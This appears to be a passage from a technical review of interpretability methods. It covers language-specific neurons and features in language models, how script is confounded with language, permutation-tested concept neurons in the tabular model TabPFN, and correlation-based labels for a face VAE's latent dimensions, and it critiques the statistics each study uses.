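Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things. Morcos and colleagues measured the overall damage from removing single units, and a filter that matters to only two of 365 classes will barely affect that measure. Chouman and colleagues removed eight filters and tested only images of the class those filters were chosen for, so both results could be true of the same network. Leavitt and Morcos showed that training can produce a good classifier with units that are much less selective, but that does not show whether an existing classifier relies on its bed filter.

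Amjad and colleagues propose that Simpson's paradox explains the 2018 result, because it can produce a negative correlation when all of a network's layers are analysed together. But Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation within each layer of their CIFAR-10 network. They found no relation in the later layers and a negative one in the early layers, which combining layers cannot explain. Amjad and colleagues found the opposite in the first layer of their clothing network. Differences between the studies could explain this remaining disagreement. The 2018 CIFAR-10 network was convolutional and used batch normalisation, which weakened the relation in Amjad and colleagues' own tests. The two groups also differed in whether they removed units singly or cumulatively. Running both kinds of removal on the same networks, with and without batch normalisation, would distinguish between these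 explanations.

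## Language-specific neurons found by activation entropy

Changing certain neurons in a language model can make it answer in a different language, which shows directly what those neurons do. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) identifies such neurons with a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). LAPE resembles the entropy score over image classes, but it uses how often a neuron is active instead of how strongly.

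### From counts of active tokens to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LAPE scores the outputs of the activation function in the model's feed-forward layers and counts a neuron as active on a token when its value is above zero. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron was active. They divided each $p_k$ by the sum over all languages and took the entropy:

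$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

A low score means a selective neuron, the reverse of entropy-based selectivity.

Suppose a neuron is active on 30 percent of French tokens, 28 percent of Spanish tokens, and 1 percent each of Hindi and Chinese tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of 0.50, 0.47, 0.017 and 0.017, and the score is 0.84 out of a possible 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

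LAPE uses activation probabilities, which are never negative, so it avoids the problem that negative mean values cause for the image-class score. However, it counts an activation barely above zero as much as a very large one. Tang and colleagues also tried the entropy of mean activations, but removing the neurons it selected interfered more with other languages than removing those selected by LAPE.

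LAPE does not depend on how active a neuron is overall. If the neuron in the example were active a hundred times less often in every language, including on only 0.3 percent of French tokens, it would still score 0.84. A neuron active on a single token in the whole corpus would score 0, the best possible value. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which is 0.515 in Meta's open model LLaMA-2 70B. The neuron in the example would fail this test even at its original activity level.

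They then select the lowest-scoring 1 percent of neurons and assign each to every language in which it exceeds the threshold. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to two other models, calls LAPE "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Any network has a lowest-scoring 1 percent, even if none of its neurons strongly prefers a language, so selection alone is weak evidence that a neuron is language-specific.

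### A score relative to the other languages

A neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages are compared, so it can change even when the neuron does not. If we drop Spanish from the example, the score falls to 0.28 out of a maximum of 1.10, and the neuron looks specific to French. If we keep Spanish and add Italian and Portuguese, with activation probabilities of 29 and 28 percent, the score rises to 1.46 out of 1.79, and the neuron looks specific to Romance languages. With a single language, every active neuron scores 0. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs several languages for comparison.

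*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative that scores neurons in one language at a time, by how often their activations exceed a 90th-percentile threshold. The printed formula takes that percentile from the same neuron's activations in the same language. Every neuron exceeds this threshold about 10 percent of the time, so the formula cannot rank neurons. The paper also describes the threshold as a percentile of the overall distribution, which would work. However, a neuron that is highly active in every language would still rank near the top for each of them, because the method does not make the comparison between languages that is needed to show a neuron is language-specific.

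### Turning languages off and on

In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 neurons. Only 836 were assigned to English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows the grades for four of the languages.

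| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Answers in each language got worse most when that language's own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons had little effect. The network clearly relies on these neurons, but "language-specific" overstates how specific some of them are, since removing the Spanish neurons harmed French answers almost as much as removing the French ones.

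Increasing the activation of language-specific neurons can correct a model that replies in the wrong language. Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the question's language to their average activation in that language. The share of replies in the right language rose from 40 to 99 percent for Indonesian and from 60 to 97 percent for Vietnamese, while answer quality changed little.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, extended this to 18 languages and six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report an average steering success of over 90 percent, but their measure is lenient. An intervention succeeds on a factual question if it raises the probability of the target-language answer relative to the source-language answer, even if the source-language answer remains more probable. From Indonesian to Malay,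 a closely related language, success was only 48 percent in a Qwen model and 57 percent in a Gemma model, about the rate expected from an intervention that favored neither language.

Their results also suggest that setting a neuron to zero may not turn it off. When they set English neurons to zero during Indonesian questions, the answers shifted towards English on 84 to 100 percent of items, depending on the model. Those neurons probably have slightly negative activations on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero increases their activation. Mondal and colleagues likewise argue that an activation of zero does not truly indicate that a neuron is deactivated.

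Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used a stricter test: they asked models six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each of 21 languages and tried to force the reply into another language. Their method sets the source language's neurons to zero or slightly below and adds the target language's average activation to the current value of each target neuron. A language classifier checks the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the lowest-scoring 5 percent of neurons, this method worked 55.4 percent of the time. Replacing the target neurons' values instead of adding to them worked 42.8 percent of the time, perhaps because it erases whatever else those neurons carry about the input. Steering by the difference between average activations, a common alternative, worked 51.2 percent of the time.

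### Choosing a language and using it well

Amplifying a language's neurons can make a model write in that language without improving its translation. Rahmanisa and colleagues separated the two effects by having models translate from English with two kinds of prompt, one that named the target language and one that did not. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores the overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. In a 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model, amplifying the French neurons raised BLEU for French from 0.3 to 25.0 when the prompt did not name the language, but lowered it from 30.5 to 29.1 when the prompt did.

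On tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying the neurons specific to the test's language changed average accuracy by between -0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and test. Amplifying neurons specific to another language lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 7.2 points on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to.

Mondal and colleagues tested whether such neurons could help a model apply a skill learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of a task, then fixed the target language's neurons at typical values while testing in that language. On XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fixing these neurons at their average values in Llama raised accuracy from 70.0 to 70.4 percent for Urdu and from 75.0 to 75.2 percent for Hindi, but lowered it from 80.5 to 79.5 percent for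 Vietnamese.

Some losses were much larger. On XQuAD, a set of questions about passages, the same intervention cut the share of exactly correct Chinese answers in Llama from 56 to 10 percent. A measure that gives credit for partial overlap fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, probably because many answers still contained the right words. Intervening on neurons chosen with the alternative score raised exact matches in Chinese from 56 to 61 percent, but no method helped consistently. Training only the language neurons did not help, and training random neurons gave similar results.

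Gurgurov and colleagues dispute this negative result. They report translation gains of up to 10 percent and modest or neutral effects on other tasks, and they argue that adding activations disrupts the model less than replacing them. Replacing activations may explain some of the losses in Mondal and colleagues' tests. But a translation gain can come from the model answering in the right language more often, as in the French example, so it is weak evidence that the neurons improve the underlying skill.

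### The version for sparse autoencoders

If a neuron contributes to a language and also to something else, overwriting it will damage both. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies LAPE to SAE features, with changed filters because these features are rarely active. In the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, at most 32 of about 131,000 features per layer are active on any token.

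To qualify, a feature must be active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of examples in some language. That is over 400 times the average rate for a feature. It must also be less than half as active in every other language as in its most active one. The earlier French and Spanish neuron would fail this rule if it were a feature. Of the model's roughly two million features, 540 qualified across 15 languages, mostly in the middle and late layers.

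The method section sets no cut-off on the entropy itself, and the half-as-active rule is weaker than it looks. A feature active on 30 percent of French tokens and 14 percent of tokens in each of the other 14 languages would pass the rule with an entropy of 2.68 nats, close to the maximum of 2.71. The rule ensures that the feature is active clearly more often in one language than in any other, but most of its activity could still be on text in those other languages.

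Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing the features selected for a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. By counting which features were active, they could identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard classifier.

They also had one language model describe each feature from examples that activated it, and another use the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The median accuracy was about 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The description of one English feature lists idioms, filler words and pronouns but never mentions English, perhaps because every example was in English. A model can therefore predict activations fairly well from a description that doesn't name the concept the feature was selected for.

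### Hindi or Devanagari

Language and writing system are strongly correlated concepts. If Hindi is a dataset's only language written in the Devanagari script, the labels "Hindi" and "Devanagari" apply to the same examples, so every score is the same for both. Statistically correcting for one of the concepts cannot separate them, because the correction requires examples of one without the other.

The earlier studies contain hints that script matters. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped, which they attribute to shared characters. When they turned off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, one reply mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages in non-Latin scripts had more language-specific neurons and shared few with Latin-script languages, while Swedish and Danish shared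 about three quarters of theirs.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) created the missing examples by transliterating sentences in nine languages with non-Latin scripts, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese, into Latin letters. This romanization changes the script but keeps the words and their order. For comparison, they also shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script but disrupts the grammar. They ran LAPE separately on each version and compared the selected neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

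The similarity between neurons for native and romanized text averaged about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, compared with about 0.60 after shuffling. Two sets of 100 neurons share 40 neurons at a similarity of 0.25 and 75 at 0.60. The neurons selected for romanized text hardly overlapped with those for English, so the models did not simply treat it as English. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi changed most of the selected neurons.

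A model might use different neurons for romanized text because it cannot read it. To check, Verma and colleagues had the models translate the native and romanized versions into English and measured the similarity to reference translations. Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 on native Russian and 0.67 on romanized Russian, so poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation for Russian. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to understand romanized text, but the results suggest that they mostly have not for Japanese and Korean.

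When LAPE is rerun on romanized text, the languages Hindi is compared with, such as Urdu and Marathi, are also in Latin letters, so a neuron's score can change even if its activity on Hindi does not. Spanish is a partial check because romanization barely alters it, and its neurons did overlap more than those of the other languages. A more direct test would take the Hindi neurons found on Devanagari text and measure how often they are active on the same sentences in Latin letters.

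Using SAE features instead of neurons did not remove the confound between language and script. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between scripts stayed low for features in every layer, while for neurons it rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers. If a language nearly always appears in one script, training an SAE does little to encourage separate features for the language and the script.

Verma and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. They set the activations of some groups to zero and replaced those of others with their averages on English text. The table gives Hindi perplexity as a multiple of its value before the intervention.

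| Hindi neurons selected | Intervention | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in both original and shuffled text | set to zero | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| only in original text | set to zero | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| in both scripts | English averages | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| only in Devanagari text | English averages | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

In the two Llama models, the neurons that matter most are those still identified as language-specific after shuffling or no longer identified after romanization, which is consistent with their being tied to script. Zeroing the neurons in the first row also made the smaller Llama model mix Latin letters into Devanagari words. The paper's main conclusion, that generation depends mostly on units unaffected by changes in surface form, fits the shuffling results but not the romanization results. The conclusion in an appendix, that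 neurons tied to script matter more, is better supported.

The sizes of these effects are less reliable. Verma and colleagues explain the drop to 0.31 by saying that the model switches to English, which it predicts more easily. That makes sense only if they measured perplexity on the model's own output, because switching to English should make fixed Hindi text harder to predict. Their figures also imply that the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity above 2,000 on English, far higher than such a model normally has on ordinary text. In one control on Gemma, zeroing random neurons multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.6, more than any targeted intervention did.

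Even if these neurons depend on script, they may not represent Devanagari in general. Romanization replaces every token in a Hindi sentence, so it would remove from the selection both neurons that respond to any Devanagari text and neurons that respond to a few common Hindi words in Devanagari. Measuring the Hindi neurons on Marathi text would help to distinguish these cases, because Marathi uses the same script with a different vocabulary.

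## Testing a neuron's selectivity against chance in a tabular model

LAPE always selects some neurons, whether or not any of them are language-specific. A search can guard against this by comparing its best scores with those it would find if neurons and concepts were unrelated. In January 2026, Knauer and Rodner searched for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, and tested the results for statistical significance. In April, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) turned the search into an interactive tool and changed one of its two measures.

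### Patients, diagnoses and neurons

TabPFN is a network trained on a large collection of synthetic tables. Given labelled rows and the rows to predict, it makes its predictions in a single pass without changing its weights. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) describes how version 2 represents each row by one token per column plus one for the label. If a row has no known label, its label token starts as a placeholder, and the prediction comes from that token after the last layer.

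Both searches used a dataset of 441,437 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Its 64 columns cover demographics, medical history, vital signs and the complaint that brought the patient in. TabPFN predicted four yes-or-no outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of those two, and admission to hospital.

The concepts were diagnoses from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which arranges its codes in levels. For example, the letter R covers signs and symptoms, R57 is shock, and R570 is cardiogenic shock. In January the list had 6,947 concepts, made up of 24 letters, 1,239 middle-level codes and 5,684 lowest-level codes. Many codes apply to only one or a few patients. For ConceptTracer, Knauer and colleagues dropped every concept with fewer than 100 cases, which left 24 letters, 282 middle-level codes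 and 354 lowest-level codes, 660 in all.

The neurons come from the label token, which has 192 values in each of 24 layers. That makes 4,608 neurons and about 3.04 million neuron-concept pairs for each outcome.

### From mutual information to a share

Both searches start from the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the label for a diagnosis. If the activations are sorted into bins, the estimate depends on the choice of bins. *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) gives an estimator that doesn't use bins. For each patient, it compares how closely the activations of patients with the same label surround that patient's activation with how closely the activations of all patients do.

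In ConceptTracer, saliency is the mutual information after rescaling to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{saliency}(i, j) = \hat{I}(a_i, b_j)$$

where $a_i$ holds the activations of neuron $i$ and $b_j$ the labels for concept $j$. Knauer and colleagues do not say how they rescale it, and the choice matters for rare diagnoses. A diagnosis that 2 percent of patients have carries only 0.14 bits of entropy. A neuron that identified those patients perfectly would have a mutual information of 0.14 bits, which becomes 1 after division by the label's entropy but stays small after division by a fixed number of bits.

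The January paper plotted a different quantity, surprisal, against selectivity. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it measures how unexpected a result is, not how strong an association is. A weak association in a very large sample can be much harder to attribute to chance than a strong one among thirty patients. The change in April therefore made saliency easier to read as an effect size, separate from significance.

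Selectivity is one concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

$$\text{selectivity}(i, j) = \frac{\text{saliency}(i, j)}{\sum_{c} \text{saliency}(i, c)}$$

These shares resemble the class shares used in the entropy score, but each concept keeps its own value, which shows which concept the neuron is most selective for. The concepts can also overlap, since a patient can have several diagnoses.

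Selectivity should be reported with saliency because it is a share of the neuron's total saliency, and a share can be high even when the total is close to zero. A neuron with a saliency of 0.001 for obesity and 0 for everything else has a selectivity of 1, although its activity barely helps predict who is obese.

### The same neuron with a different list

Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.06 for heart failure, and its saliencies for all other concepts add up to 0.04. Its selectivity for heart failure is 0.06/0.10, or 0.60. If we add a second concept, "cardiac insufficiency", that applies to exactly the same patients, it will also have a saliency of 0.06. The selectivity for heart failure then falls to 0.06/0.16, or 0.375, even though neither the neuron nor its saliency for heart failure has changed.

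A new concept that only partly overlaps with heart failure lowers the selectivity less. If it has half the saliency of heart failure, perhaps because many of the same patients have both, the selectivity falls to 6/13, or 0.46. Adding a duplicate concept doesn't change the original's Pearson correlation with the neuron, and the duplicate has the same correlation. Correlated concepts therefore lower a share-based score, whereas several of them can have a high Pearson correlation with the same neuron. A low selectivity may be misread as a sign that the neuron mixes unrelated things when the list only contains several names for one thing.

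Unrelated concepts can lower the score too, because their estimated mutual information tends to be above zero. If 282 irrelevant concepts each contribute 0.001, they add 0.282 to the denominator, and the heart-failure neuron's selectivity drops from 0.60 to 0.16. Selectivities from the January search, which included thousands of rare codes, are therefore hard to compare with those from April.

Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller concept sets tend to give higher selectivity. Their significant pairs form two clusters, with higher selectivity for the 24 letters and lower selectivity for the more detailed codes. They attribute the gap to the normalisation, which suggests that they compute the shares separately at each level. A neuron equally salient for every concept would have a selectivity of 0.042 among the 24 letters and 0.0035 among the 282 middle-level codes. A selectivity of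 0.03 is below average for the letters but more than eight times the average for the middle-level codes.

### Shuffling the diagnoses

If all 3.04 million pairs were unrelated and each were tested separately at the usual 5 percent level, about 152,000 would come out significant. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond to emotional scenes. They had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows a similar effect in BERT, a language model, after replacing its learned weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the activations still correlated significantly, at the 5 percent level, with whether the review was positive. The same inflation of false positives can affect any search for the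 best match, whether among the latent dimensions of a face model or between dimensions and known factors.

ConceptTracer estimates chance by shuffling. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Put the rows of the concept table in a random order and leave the activations alone, so that each patient's activations now sit beside another patient's diagnoses.
2. Recompute saliency and selectivity for the pairs.
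3. Record the highest saliency and the highest selectivity found anywhere in the search.

The corrected p-value of a real pair is the share of rounds in which the highest score among all shuffled pairs equals or exceeds the real pair's score. Using the highest score corrects for the fact that, among three million pairs, some can score high by chance.

Each shuffle keeps a patient's diagnoses together, so cardiogenic shock still implies shock, and heart failure still occurs with high blood pressure as often as before. Correcting with the highest shuffled saliency accounts for these correlations. Adding an exact duplicate of a diagnosis leaves that value unchanged, whereas Bonferroni's method, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, would count the duplicate as a second chance of a false alarm. This correction also needs far less computing, since an ordinary permutation test with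 Bonferroni correction would need over 60 million shuffles before any pair could pass.

Knauer and colleagues use the Bonferroni rule to combine a pair's two p-values, one for saliency and one for selectivity. The usual form of that rule doubles the smaller p-value, so a pair could pass on one measure alone. A claim that a pair is both salient and selective would need both p-values to be small.

The shuffle also wrongly treats visits as interchangeable, although some patients came more than once. The test set has 88,287 visits by 65,169 people. Two visits by the same person are likely to share a medical history and some diagnoses, and shuffling visits one by one breaks up that similarity. The shuffled scores then vary too little, which makes the p-values too small. With about 1.35 visits per person, the error is probably modest, but shuffling whole patients would avoid it.

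### The pairs that passed

Both papers choose the best pairs with a Pareto front, the set of pairs for which no other pair scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. ConceptTracer then rescales the two scores to the same range and marks the pair on the front with the highest sum as best overall. The table shows the January significance results and the diagnoses on the April fronts. The training sets are small because most outcomes are rare and the researchers discarded patients without the outcome to balance the groups. For April, they also removed training patients who appear in the test set.

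| Outcome | Training visits, January | Significant in January | Training visits, April | Diagnoses on the April front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 512 | no | 352 | cancers, circulatory diseases, obesity, fluid and electrolyte disorders |
| Intensive care within 12 hours | 2,712 | yes | 1,318 | mental disorders, depressive episode |
| Either of the above | 2,948 | no | 1,498 | mental disorders, depressive episode |
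| Admission to hospital | 10,000 | yes | 7,512 | mental disorders, depressive episode, heart failure |

Knauer and Rodner describe the saliency and selectivity they found as moderate. A strict grandmother cell would have a selectivity of 1, so "moderate" here means that a neuron is most strongly associated with one diagnosis but also measurably associated with others. In April, at most 46 of the 4,608 neurons (fewer than 1 percent) were significantly salient and selective. This time all four outcomes had significant pairs. The shorter concept list and the new saliency measure are more likely explanations than more training data, which cannot be the reason because the April training sets were smaller.

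One April example gives a rough estimate of how exclusive such a neuron is. Neuron 162 in layer 0 is on the front for E87, a code for disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. For the neighbouring code E86, volume depletion, its saliency is 0.12 lower and its selectivity 0.03 lower. Selectivity is saliency divided by the neuron's total saliency, so the total must be about 0.12/0.03, or 4, and between 3.3 and 5 allowing for rounding. Saliency cannot exceed 1, so the neuron's selectivity for E87 is at most about 0.3. At least 70 percent of its total saliency therefore belongs to other diagnoses, even though this pairing of neuron and diagnosis is among the best of three million.

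Statistical significance is easy to reach here if the sample was as large as it appears. The activations probably come from the test set, because finding 354 low-level codes with 100 cases each among the 352 training visits would require an average of about a hundred codes per visit. With 88,287 visits, even a Pearson correlation of 0.02 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three million pairs.

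Mental disorders recur in three rows, which is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Depressive episode (F32) is one of the codes under mental disorders (F), and every patient with the second outcome also has the third.

Both papers compare the search with sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a diagnosis from activations. One method fits a classifier to all the neurons together and picks the neuron that contributes most. The other fits a separate classifier to each neuron and picks the one that fits best. In the April paper, both methods missed the most selective pairs. Knauer and colleagues conclude that finding the best pairs may require an exhaustive search. But an exhaustive search will always match or beat the probes on the two measures it uses to choose pairs, and the probes choose neurons for how well they predict a diagnosis, not for selectivity.

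### Diagnoses in the inputs

Shuffling tests whether a neuron and a diagnosis are independent, but they can be dependent for uninteresting reasons. For example, the input columns include medical history, and a neuron that just passes on the column for fluid and electrolyte disorders will have a high saliency for E87. Knauer and colleagues see a finer distinction in neuron 162 because it responds less to E86, which belongs to the same column. That difference could still come from other columns, such as blood pressure, that differ between the two groups of patients.

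Information about the inputs can reach these neurons early through the label token. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar gave TabPFN tables in which the target was $a \cdot b + c$ and trained linear probes on the label token alone. By layer 5 the probes recovered $a$, $b$ and $c$ with high accuracy. For such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a stricter comparison, in which the same analysis is run on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Random mixtures of the columns would also carry information about diagnoses, so only scores above the random network's would suggest that TabPFN had learned something.

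The outcome may also link a neuron to a diagnosis. A neuron near the last layer may track the predicted risk of death, in which case it will be associated with any diagnosis that raises or lowers that risk. Neuron 145 in layer 22 is on the front for circulatory diseases when the outcome is death in hospital. In patients with such a disease, irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure are two of the four columns that share the most information with its activation. Knauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron integrates related inputs. A neuron that tracks risk could show the same pattern, and comparing patients with equal predicted risk would help distinguish the two explanations.

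A neuron's preference may also depend on the table given to the model. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar trained a probe to read the coefficients of a linear rule within one large table, but could not train one that worked across separate runs with different tables. They infer that each run encodes the coefficients differently. If the encoding of diagnoses also varies between runs, a neuron selective for heart failure in one hospital's data could lose that preference in another's.

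Neither search shows that the predictions depend on the selected neurons. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call the January evidence correlational. They intervene on a later version, TabPFN-2.5, but on its attention heads, which weight the information passed between tokens, rather than on its neurons. In the first layer, two heads had almost equally concentrated attention, with normalised entropies of 0.22 to 0.24. Removing one clearly changed the predictions, while removing the other had almost no effect.

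The way TabPFN makes predictions suggests a useful test for the diagnosis neurons. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that version 2 behaves much like a weighted vote, in which a few labelled rows receive most of the attention at layer 9 and their labels largely determine the result. Forcing equal attention to all rows at that layer cut accuracy from 87 to 49 percent. A heart-failure neuron in an earlier layer could affect predictions by making the model treat patients with heart failure as similar to one another. Fixing the neuron's value at its average across all patients would show whether the model then attends to different rows for patients with heart failure, and whether their predictions change more than other patients' do.

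## Latent dimensions of a face model scored by Pearson correlation

Besides the CIFAR-10 classifier, Chouman and colleagues analysed a beta-VAE with 512 latent dimensions. They trained it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels per face, such as whether the person is smiling or wearing glasses. They ran 1,000 test photographs through the encoder, averaged each dimension's values over image positions, and computed the Pearson correlation between every dimension and every attribute, for a total of 20,480 correlations. For each dimension, they kept the five correlations with the largest absolute values and named the dimension after the top attribute.

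The running example is dimension 63, which has its highest correlation, 0.303, with "Wearing_Lipstick". The stored description is that the dimension "primarily encodes" this attribute. The squared correlation is 0.09, so the dimension and the label share only about 9 percent of their variance. "Primarily" can therefore only mean that no other listed attribute had a higher correlation. The dimension may also encode something correlated with lipstick, such as other makeup or sex, rather than lipstick itself.

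If half the faces wear lipstick and the dimension follows a bell curve in each group, the two group means are about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Someone who guessed from the dimension alone whether a face wears lipstick would be right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### The ceiling for yes-or-no labels

A correlation can also be low because of the label. A yes-or-no label has two values and a latent dimension has a whole range, so the two cannot lie on a straight line even when one determines the other. Suppose a dimension $x$ has a standard normal distribution, and a face has the attribute exactly when $x$ is above a threshold $t$. The covariance between the two is then $\varphi(t)$, the height of the bell curve at the threshold. If $p$ is the share of faces with the attribute, the correlation is

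$$r_{\max} = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

At a prevalence of 50 percent, the threshold is 0 and the correlation is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. At 5 percent, the threshold is 1.645 and the correlation is 0.103/0.218, or 0.47. These are the highest correlations a normally distributed dimension can reach at those prevalences. The table also gives the maximum Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation after replacing the dimension's values with their ranks.

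| Faces with the attribute | Highest Pearson correlation | Highest Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 20 percent | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 5 percent | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1 percent | 0.27 | 0.17 |

A dimension that perfectly determined an attribute found in 1 percent of faces would therefore correlate less strongly with that attribute than dimension 63 does with lipstick.

Ranking by raw correlation favours common attributes because their ceiling is higher. A correlation of 0.40 with an attribute that half the faces have is 50 percent of the ceiling for that attribute, while a correlation of 0.30 with one that 5 percent have is 63 percent of its ceiling.

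Dividing by the ceiling gives the biserial correlation. It assumes that the label comes from cutting a normally distributed quantity at a threshold, which is plausible for smiling but less so for glasses. The division also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 images, a typical error of 0.03 in the correlation becomes 0.04 at 50 percent prevalence and 0.07 at 5 percent.

The ceiling also depends on the shape of the dimension's distribution. A dimension with two separate clusters, one for faces with glasses and one for faces without, could have a correlation close to 1. But training pushes the latent dimensions towards a normal distribution, so such clusters should be uncommon.

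### The largest correlation expected by chance

Every dimension gets five attributes, however small the correlations, so some could come from chance alone. If a dimension and an attribute are unrelated, their correlation over $n$ images varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.032 for 1,000 images. Among $N$ unrelated pairs, the expected number with a correlation beyond $r$ in either direction is about

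$$2N\left(1 - \Phi(r\sqrt{n})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 20,480 pairs, this gives 32 beyond 0.10, 0.8 beyond 0.13 and 0.04 beyond 0.15. The largest chance correlation would therefore typically be about 0.13, and it would exceed 0.15 in only about 4 percent of such searches.

Dimension 63 easily passes this test. Its correlation is more than nine standard deviations from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.36. Labels based on weaker correlations are less secure, because a dimension unrelated to all 40 attributes would still have a top attribute, usually with a correlation of about 0.08. Chouman and colleagues print a description of dimension 0 that lists "Male" as the main attribute it encodes but calls the correlation weak.

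The 20,480 pairs are not independent, because many dimensions resemble one another and many attributes occur together. This makes little difference to the estimate, since with a tenth as many independent pairs, the largest correlation expected by chance would still be between 0.11 and 0.12. The shuffling test that Knauer and colleagues used for diagnoses would give a more exact threshold.

### Near-copies of dimension 63

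Dimension 63 has a correlation above 0.9 with 156 other dimensions, so the lipstick label does not single it out. Suppose another dimension correlates with it at exactly 0.9. If the difference between them is unrelated to lipstick, the other dimension's correlation with lipstick is about 0.27. Without that assumption, any value from -0.14 to 0.69 is mathematically possible, so the other dimension could be a much better or much worse indicator of lipstick than dimension 63.

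Combining the near-copies would probably add little. If all 157 dimensions correlated with one another at 0.9 and with lipstick at 0.303, their average would correlate with lipstick at only 0.32.

Chouman and colleagues also cluster the dimensions into 20 "semantic families", using one minus the absolute correlation as the distance. The family named after lipstick has 35 members, so it can include at most 34 of the 156 near-copies. If the counts come from the same correlations, at least 122 near-copies must be in other families. Dimensions in differently named families can therefore behave almost identically.

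So much redundancy is surprising in a beta-VAE, since its training objective favours independent dimensions. Noise could explain it. The objective applies to the random draws that the decoder receives, while researchers often analyse the encoder's means. The stored variance of dimension 63 is 0.0174. If this is the variance of its mean, and noise makes up the rest of a total variance of about 1, two dimensions like this could have means that correlate at 0.9 but draws that correlate at only 0.02.

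This would also matter for editing faces. The system changes an attribute by shifting a dimension by two standard deviations. For dimension 63, that would be about 0.26, much less than the noise the decoder already receives in that dimension. The stored advice is to also change correlated dimensions "for stronger effect", while another entry suggests pruning dimension 63 as redundant. Chouman and colleagues describe their face edits as qualitative, so these labels lack the kind of evidence they got for the classifier by zeroing filters.

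### Curved and circular relations

Spearman correlation is useful when a relation is curved but always goes in the same direction. If a factor is the exponential of a standard normal dimension, the dimension determines it completely, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.76. Their Spearman correlation is 1, because ranking the images by either variable gives the same order. Spearman correlation is also less sensitive to a few extreme values, because it uses only ranks.

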